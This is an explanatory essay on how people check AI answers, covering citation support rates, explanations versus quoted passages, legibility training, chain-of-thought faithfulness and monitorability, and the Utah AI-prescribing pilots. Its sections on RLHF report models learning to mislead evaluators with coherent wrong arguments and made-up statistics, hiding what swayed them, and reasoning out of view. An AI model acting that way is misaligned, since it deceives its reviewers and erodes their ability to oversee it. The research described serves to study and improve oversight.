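In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people assess how four AI search engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, answered 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation that strong was presumably calculated from averages for the four products rather than from individual answers, so it may not hold more widely. The researchers' plausible explanation is that some products copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant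 text.

Later scores with the same names can measure different things. *DEEPRUBRIC*, a 2026 method for training research agents, uses a language model as the grader and accepts a citation as precise if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. A page that covered only heart health would pass for the cycling sentence even if no other source mentioned cholesterol. A buyer who compares a 2026 precision score with the 74.5% from 2023 may therefore see progress that comes partly from an easier test.

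### Real pages that don't say what the answer says

The largest gap in recent systems is between citing a relevant page and citing one that supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured this gap at the consulting firm PwC. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model judged topic and support, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments on support. The table gives four of the results.

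| | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support of all 14 models, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest among the leading companies' models.

Support also fell as the models did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages. A report based on two tool calls probably has few citations, so the starting figures are less certain than the later ones. But support for GPT-5.4 also fell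 between ten calls and 150, from 46% to 17%.

This doesn't mean that half the claims were false, because the judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, left out part of it, or left the judge unsure. It considered each page separately, so two sources that supported a sentence only together could both fail. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' software attached it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The sample may also be small. Each model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model rather than the 130 the paper describes.

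Newer models may well do better. Research on AI dates quickly, and *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that the median model in comparative studies was 474 days old when the study appeared. Most of the models in the PwC test were newer than that, but their makers have since released stronger ones. Until someone repeats the PwC test on those, the Stanford result shouldn't reassure anyone that cited sources support a model's claims, because a model can misreport sources even when all of them are real.

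Unsupported claims are harder for a reader to catch than invented sources. The bookkeeper can spot a dead link in a second, and software can do it for free. But if the link opens a real page about home-office deductions, the citation looks right. Only someone who finds the relevant paragraph and compares it with the answer will notice that the limit applies to employees, not freelancers. AI can do some of this comparison, as the judge in the PwC study did, but someone has to know how far to trust it.

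### Passages, explanations or the whole document

An AI system can shorten that comparison by showing the reader a few relevant passages or by explaining why the source supports the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency tested both methods against giving people the whole document.

They recruited 162 people in the United States and asked each to judge 15 answers, five from each of three news articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. In one article, for example, feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer was that it had raised breeding success by 35%. A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword-search formula matched most closely to the answer. The rest saw an explanation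 written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the others. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people catch is

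0.5 + (correct judgments − answers accepted)/0.6.

People who saw explanations accepted nearly every answer and caught significantly fewer of the wrong ones than either other group. They also gave the AI that produced the answers a higher trust rating, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 from those who had the whole article. The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so a company that measured only accuracy might choose the explanations because they are fastest.

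Speed doesn't make up for this. At these rates, a reviewer would catch about 17 mistakes an hour with the whole article, 26 with passages and 17 with explanations. (These figures are rough because the times cover only correct judgments.) But people who used passages rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those who used the whole article, and somebody would have to redo that work.

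Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if mistakes were rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would judge about 95% of the answers correctly and the passage group about 84%. But the explanation group would accept 30 of the wrong answers, while the passage group would accept only 10.

The explanations in this experiment were particularly likely to mislead. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An explanation that argued both for and against an answer might do less harm. The model was also small and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the participants were members of the public with no stake in the result. Still, the findings agree with Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, in which search results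 and quotations helped raters but the AI's verdict and reasoning made them worse at catching its mistakes.

Passages are less dependable when an answer draws on several parts of a document. On lists and summaries, people who had the whole article were significantly more accurate than those who had explanations. They were also more accurate than those who had passages, though not significantly. A bookkeeper can check a single deduction limit against one paragraph, but may need the full guide to check a summary of who qualifies.

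The researchers found the passages by searching the article for text that matched the finished answer. The answer didn't necessarily come from those passages, but they still helped people catch mistakes. When people check a claim against a known document, it evidently matters more that the evidence is relevant and quick to read than that the system used it.

### Whether anyone opens the source

These catch rates apply only to people who look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who hadn't opened it, and checking was the participants' only task. The experiment therefore can't show how often readers open sources in ordinary use, which strongly affects how much a citation helps. If a bookkeeper opens the passages for one answer in ten, chosen at random, and catches 81% of the mistakes in those answers, they catch only about 8% of all the mistakes. Opening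 twice as many passages would then help far more than improving the passages.

A citation can help a little even if nobody opens it, because readers can see from the address what kind of source it is. A link to the tax authority deserves more trust than a link to an anonymous forum post. In the study by Rao and colleagues, 18% of GPT-5.1's citations pointed to Reddit, a discussion site. But readers can't tell from the address whether the page supports the claim. In the PwC test, most pages were at least on topic, and readers who take a relevant-looking link as proof may end up more confident in a wrong answer than they would have been with no link. People who compare AI answers also tend to prefer those with more citations, whether or not the citations support the claims.

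Opening the source isn't always enough either. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who asks about a telescope's latest discoveries probably knows too little to spot which statements the sources don't support. Experts can miss errors too. Topaz studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, so after using one to polish a commentary, he checked every citation. A journal editor still found a reference the chatbot had invented.

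Developers can at least make each check quicker. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to its specific evidence, show where sources contradict each other, and make checking easy. This would also help a bookkeeper notice that the chatbot had picked the one page that agreed with it.

Citations could also go where readers most want them. Liu and colleagues held that every factual statement, even an obvious one, needs a source, but a reader with ten minutes can't open forty links. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had 402 people compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose the one that needed a citation more. People favored medical claims over every other category and chose sentences with numbers 62% of the time. All 11 models chose sentences with numbers less often than people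 did, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close. In a tax answer, the dollar limit on a deduction needs a link more than the definition of a home office does.

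## Reasoning a reader can follow

Many answers have no source to cite. If a chatbot calculates a deduction from a client's rent, floor plan and moving date, no web page contains the result. The bookkeeper can redo the calculation or check the chatbot's reasoning for mistakes. Checking the reasoning is usually faster, but it works only if the mistakes are visible in it.

### Readable, checkable and faithful reasoning

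Reasoning can be easy to read and still contain a mistake that readers miss. Suppose the chatbot writes that the client's rent rose 10% last year and fell 10% this year, so it is back where it started and the deduction stays the same. A busy reader could easily accept this, but a rent of $2,000 would have risen to $2,200 and then fallen to $1,980.

Reasoning can also be checkable but almost unreadable. Mathematicians sometimes write proofs for Lean, a program that tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones. Such a proof may run to pages of terse commands that few people can follow, but Lean will reject it if any step fails. A person still has to check that the stated theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

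A clear and correct explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Suppose the bookkeeper mentions expecting a deduction of $2,400. That remark may influence the chatbot to answer $2,400, even if the calculation it writes out never mentions the remark. If the calculation is correct, the bookkeeper can use the answer. But the chatbot may agree just as readily if the bookkeeper expects a wrong figure next time, and the bookkeeper can't tell that from the explanation.

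Legible reasoning is reasoning that a reader can follow and check. Faithfulness is a separate property, which is whether the reasoning accurately shows where the answer came from. Faithful reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer.

### When an explanation improves a decision

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, an explanation should help the person accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and ideally make better decisions than the person or the AI would alone.

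To do that, Fok and Weld argue, the person needs a way to tell whether a particular answer is right. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and needs to solve only the mazes where the path runs through a wall. (Even this works in one direction only, since a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists.)

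Unlike the drawn path, most explanations describe what influenced the AI, for example by highlighting the words that led it to classify a film review as positive. Those words may well be positive even if the review ends by calling the film terrible. In other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could let anyone confirm the answer at the time. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely help a person and an AI working together outperform the better of the two alone.

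They support this with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but there was also a gain when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

The match is suspiciously neat, since Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were published, and some of their classifications look like close calls. For example, two experiments gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld counted only the one with interactive rationales as allowing verification. Still, the results of the later Google DeepMind and Australian experiments are mostly consistent with their conclusion. In both, people caught more mistakes with quoted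 evidence than with AI explanations.

The claim that people need to verify answers is too strong as a general rule about advice, though. In the dot experiments, people couldn't verify the AI's answers, but they used its confidence to beat both their own accuracy and the AI's. An explanation can also expose a mistake without proving any answer right. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a spot outside the lung. That explanation is useful because it is faithful. An invented one would presumably have pointed to the lung.

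Where verification is possible, it is worth a lot. If the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability c, and the person can always recognize a right answer, their joint accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. In the earlier case, where the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 55%, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 97.75%. That is about 22 mistakes in 1,000 answers, compared with 50 when the person has only a weak confidence signal. Real checking takes time and sometimes fails, so these accuracies are upper limits.

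### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Training language models for legibility largely began with *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI team first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

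The researchers then set up a game adapted from Anil and colleagues (2021). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Before each problem, the researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful, by writing a correct solution that convinces the verifier, or sneaky, by writing a wrong one that convinces it.

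The reward depends on s, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that batch of attempts.

| | Prover told to be helpful | Prover told to be sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, above-average score | +s | −s |
| Wrong solution, above-average score | −s | +s |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, both right and wrong. The verifier learns from the sneaky solutions to catch subtler mistakes. The helpful prover can then earn a high score only by writing solutions that a weaker reader can see are right.

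Over several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the model's had been before this training, and far more of them were correct. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also helped human readers.

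Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover was less accurate than the model they had trained only for right answers, a gap they call a legibility tax. Later rounds narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are available in grade-school mathematics but often not in tax advice.

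A more recent method doesn't need known answers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it, and all three improved. But reasoning that leads plainly to a wrong answer is also informative about the output, so this reward doesn't replace the verifier in making mistakes easier to find.

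### Training a model to win approval

Developers also commonly train models on people's judgments of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this can make wrong answers harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge work the models produced before and after the training.

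Two rewards were tried for the questions. One imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

| | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
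| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

Training made the question-answering model's arguments more coherent. Before training, it might begin by defending answer A and end up defending B, which revealed the mistake. Afterward, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and backed it with selected quotations or made-up statistics. The programs became more tangled, so the students relied more on running their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

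The evaluators put in as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on each question both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The reward seems to be the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, and most people could read the passages in about 15 minutes. The programming reward was only a stand-in for human approval. It required a program to pass the two simplest tests, because the students usually wrote only a few simple tests themselves.

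Kirchner's verifier and Wen's rewards both measured correctness imperfectly, but they led to opposite results. One likely reason is that Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the helpful prover for being right. Another is that they kept retraining the verifier on the prover's latest ways of fooling it, whereas Wen's models could exploit the same weaknesses throughout.

The same concern now affects how developers treat the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has committed not to train the reasoning of its frontier models directly, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. If a developer trained that text to be shorter or more readable, it might no longer reflect how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct, as a compromise. A bookkeeper could then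 get a clear calculation to check, though it might not be the one that produced the answer.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

Researchers commonly test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

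*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that gave models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so readers can't take length as a sign of candor.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The bookkeeper would most want to know when a user's suggested answer had influenced the model, but models acknowledged this in only 53.9% of the cases where it had happened.

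The exact percentages depend on who or what grades the responses. In related work, Young had three automated methods classify the same 10,276 responses, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that suggested a user's preferred answer, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection. Any explanation in words must leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, so the written steps had contributed to the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

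They also sampled many responses to each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its responses would reach the same figure over 16 independent tries, and a bookkeeper normally reads one response. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but the omission still keeps a reader from learning what swayed the model.

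Customers may not see the full reasoning. OpenAI supplies summaries instead of the raw text, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies make available. This could matter a good deal, because in Young's keyword search about 87.5% of the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did.

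### Less of the work on the page

Recent models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 10, 2026) examined where this ability comes from. Monitorability here means how well an observer can identify things about a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. The researchers measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like, but they didn't measure monitorability directly.

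OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

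The issue had already become public in September, when safety researchers said OpenAI's Astra model seemed to reason less in visible text. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

When a model reasons without writing anything down, the effect on a human reader depends on what they need the reasoning for. A model that works out a deduction this way can still set out the calculation afterward, and a bookkeeper can check it line by line. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a folder is worse off, because an account written afterward may leave out the real cause.

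### Recording an argument once for every reader

Even honest, well-written reasoning can take a long time to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, attributes much of that time to reconstructing the argument. An author knows which evidence supports which claim and what each step assumes, but prose presents all this in sequence and leaves many of the connections implicit. Every reviewer then has to find the claims, match them to the evidence and work out the unstated assumptions before judging whether the argument holds.

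Ma proposes that authors record this structure in a "blueprint" alongside the paper. The blueprint is a diagram that shows claims, evidence and assumptions as separate points, connected by links with labels such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer can pick one claim, look at what supports it and attach an objection there. Software can flag a claim that the author has marked as supported but linked to nothing. Such a diagram could also quickly show which results depend on a faulty step, such as the sign error behind OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

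The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to split long proofs into small pieces for Lean. Contributors, including some non-experts, could work on one piece without understanding the whole proof. Lean can check each piece definitively, but most research has no equivalent check, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

Whether a blueprint is worth making depends on how many people will read it. If it takes the author ten hours and saves each reader half an hour, it breaks even at 20 readers. A widely used medical study would easily have that many, but a memo for one client wouldn't. Ma expects AI agents to take on much of the work of building blueprints, which would reduce the number of readers needed. But the time saved for readers is still a hypothesis, and Ma acknowledges that authors could do extra work that saves reviewers little time. An author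 could also hide the hard part of an argument in one vague box, or fill a neat diagram with false support.

### Who pays for legibility

A legibility tax can be worthwhile if readers catch enough extra mistakes. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and readers catch 30% of its mistakes, while a more legible model is right 92% of the time and readers catch 60% of its mistakes. If people read all of 1,000 answers, 35 mistakes remain with the more accurate model and 32 with the more legible one. If nobody reads them, 50 and 80 remain. The legible model leaves fewer mistakes only if people read at least 91% of the answers. If its accuracy were 94%, reading about half would be enough.

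A developer that sells one model to everyone must therefore choose between the more legible model and the more accurate one. The legible model would help customers who read nearly everything it writes, but those who run it unattended would get more mistakes and no benefit. The developer would also rank lower on any leaderboard that counts only right answers. If it sells the more accurate model, reviewers spend longer on each answer, and clients suffer from the mistakes those reviewers miss.

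A company can sometimes make a model easier to monitor by using more computing power, without giving up accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor. The smaller model costs more to run for the same result, so a customer who pays by the amount of text generated may be charged more.

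## Whether the same properties also let systems run without people

A developer who wants people to stay in charge of AI might work on informative confidence, honest abstention, checkable citations and legible reasoning instead of simply raising accuracy. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. These properties improve supervised work.
2. They improve unattended work less.
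3. Supplying them doesn't make it cheaper to remove the person.
4. So building them favors oversight over autonomy.

The experiments described so far mostly support the claim about supervised work, although ordinary hedging barely helped people and AI-written explanations made them catch fewer mistakes. The other two premises are less well supported.

### Acting on doubt with nobody watching

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, System A makes 100 mistakes and gives no warnings, while System B makes 150 but flags 200 answers that contain 130 of them. Suppose an office runs both unattended and has B decline the 200 questions it would have flagged. A then gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while B gives 780 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns nothing, B scores higher whenever a mistake loses more than 1.5 points.

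The flags are therefore useful even without a reviewer. An unattended agent can also respond to its own low confidence by passing the task to a stronger model or undoing its changes. It may need such signals more than a supervised assistant does, because a person can make up for an assistant's moderate reliability.

Citations and legible reasoning prevent mistakes only if a person or software reads the source or the calculation. The claim that these properties help unattended work less than supervised work is therefore plausible for citations and reasoning, but not for confidence and abstention.

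### Leaving four-fifths of the answers unreviewed

Flags can also make it easier to remove the reviewer. System B's 800 unflagged answers contain only 20 mistakes, an error rate of 2.5%. A firm that tolerates that rate can let those 800 take effect without review and have people check only the other 200, which is called selective automation. The firm couldn't do the same with A, although A is more accurate overall, because about 10% of any answers left unreviewed would be wrong. To get down to 20 mistakes with A, the firm would have to check 800 answers.

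Whether flags reduce reviewing depends on how much the firm would have reviewed without them. Suppose each mistake costs the firm $100 and a reviewer fixes every mistake in the answers they check. Checking one of B's unflagged answers saves $2.50 on average, because the answer has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The average saving is $65 for a flagged answer and $10 for one of A's answers. A check is worth making if it costs less than it saves on average.

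| Cost of one check | Answers worth checking with System A | Answers worth checking with System B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 200 |
| $5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| $1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a check costs $5, a firm should review all of A's answers but only the fifth that B flags, so the flags reduce human review. When a check costs $20, the flags increase it, because a firm would review none of A's answers but would still employ someone to review the ones B flags.

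As the bottom row shows, if a citation or a clear calculation cuts the cost of a check from $5 to $1, all of B's answers become worth checking again, which is a reason to keep reviewers. Making checks cheaper and making doubtful answers easier to find both help the reviewer, but they can have opposite effects on how many answers are worth checking.

The firm also has to know that its unflagged answers are, and remain, 97.5% right. If it checked 100 of them, it would expect to find two or three mistakes, and it might need several such samples to notice that the error rate had doubled. Even a firm that automates most of its work therefore has a reason to keep somebody checking.

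### A cascade that ends in a person

Some researchers build selective automation into the system itself. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a cascade in which a small language model answers first and a larger one takes over if that answer looks doubtful. If the system is too uncertain, the question goes to a human expert. The main tests used a small model with 1 billion parameters and a large one with 8 billion, on questions from school science tests and medical exams.

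The best method asked the large model whether the small model's answer was right and used the probability it gave to "yes". This takes little computing power because a model needs much less to read an answer than to write one. The researchers measured how much accuracy the cascade gained for each extra unit of computing power, compared with simply switching from the small model to the large one. The gain per unit was 118% higher on the easier science questions and 38% higher on the harder ones. On the two medical sets the differences were 5.6% and −3.7%, with standard errors of nearly 10 points, so the cascade had no measurable advantage there. It had no clear advantage on any set when the small model judged its own answers.

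Those figures cover only the handover between models. In a second experiment, the cascade could also call the expert, whose answers came from the answer key rather than a real person. Each call carried a tenth of the penalty for a mistake. After each batch of the expert's answers, the system adjusted its thresholds for accepting an answer or passing it on. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower combined penalty for mistakes, computing and calls than either model alone on three of the four sets.

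This design aims to use less of the expert's time, and it uses the expert's answers to determine when to consult them next. But it gets feedback only on the questions it passes to the expert, so its confident mistakes go undetected. It also consults the expert based on how uncertain the confidence estimate is, not how low it is, so the large model's answer can go out unreviewed even when it has a well-established 50% chance of being right.

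### How a supervised trial can end supervision

A firm can also stop reviewing because the system has done well under review. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI app prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages, based on the company's description. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterward. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

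To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If oversight means being able to stop an output before it takes effect, routine oversight ends after the first 100 patients. Later reviews can reveal a pattern of bad prescriptions, but only after patients have received them.

A hundred patients is a small sample. If the physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 170. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

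The agreement rate is a kind of success rate, so a company could meet the target without any of the four properties. But the pilot relies on something like abstention. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app treats only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. Sending the hard cases to doctors makes it easier to reach 95% agreement on the rest. Legible reasoning could also speed up the physicians' reviews, and the company would then need less time to gather the evidence for ending them.

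Utah sets a higher bar in another pilot, which lets an AI from the company Legion renew psychiatric prescriptions but not issue new ones. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterward. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. The AI must also hand the patient over to a clinician if the patient asks or if it detects signs of suicidality or mania.

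The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of arrangement, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Other critics accept the principle but want a harder test. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, who must complete years of training and testing before they get a license.

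Supervision doesn't always end quickly. Utah's first pilot, which began in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a first stage of only 250 patients. The pilot was still in that stage in May, when its first five months of results came out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI had generally agreed with the physicians, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data.

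### When software does the checking

Citations and legible reasoning favor oversight only if people, rather than software, use them. Software can already test whether a link works and, less dependably, whether the page supports the claim. In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, a small model learned to judge written solutions. A firm could use checkers like these to decide which answers need no human review.

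Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, tested a system that leaves most of the checking to cheap models. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and one of two small models scored each answer. The system combined that score with how many of the other answers agreed. It accepted high scorers, rejected low scorers and sent the rest to a more expensive check, whose verdicts they treated as correct. It also sent a few randomly chosen accepted and rejected answers to that check, so it could catch confident mistakes that Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade would miss.

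On four sets of mathematics, logic and trivia questions, the system used the expensive check for 15% to 25% of answers. Its total checking cost was 26% to 37% of the cost of using that check on every answer. It accepted 14% to 20% of the wrong answers, within the researchers' target of at most 20%. When each small model worked alone under an earlier method, it accepted 26% to 84% of the wrong answers.

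No person took part at any stage. The expensive check was a program on two of the sets and GPT-4o on the others. But a system that lets through up to a fifth of wrong answers would be far too unreliable for a pharmacy. The small models were also poor judges on their own. On the mathematics problems, they gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 out of 1, so the system depended heavily on agreement between answers and on feedback from the expensive check.

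Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such checks can't establish whether an answer is true. If a model has learned the same error from many sources, all its answers will agree on it. They add that a citation lets someone check what a source says but not how the model weighed it against other evidence. For example, an engineer can look up a coding rule that an AI cites, but can't look up whether the AI was right to favor speed over readability.

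The objection holds for agreement, but it is weaker when a check uses outside evidence. For example, a program that runs code and compares the output with the correct result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

### Code and research proposals

Machine checking threatens reviewers much more in some jobs than in others. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) expects rapid automation of tasks with clear tests, such as code with a test suite or mathematics with formal proofs. Work that depends on judgment, such as strategy or design, should take longer to automate.

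Liang illustrates this with a formula for the human effort each decision takes:

n(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02.

n is the share of decisions on which the AI can't predict what the person wants, and v is how fully software can check the result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If n is 0.3, the effort falls from 0.37 with no automatic checking to 0.08 with perfect checking. The constants are assumptions, so the formula can't predict how many reviewers a firm will need. Tests can also be incomplete, as the students' own tests were in the study by Wen and colleagues.

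Research proposals are a good example of work without a clear test, because nobody can run a program to tell which of two ideas is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored at least two points higher out of five and the researcher was strongly confident. They estimate that other researchers' scores would favor the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

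The margins of error are about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 may do little better than chance. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results. But Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, and the researchers think future models could match people. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* suspected that neither people nor models had a fair chance, estimating that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

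People are also unreliable judges of this work. The researchers agreed only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. A firm that keeps a person in charge of such decisions gets a judge who is better than current models but still fallible.

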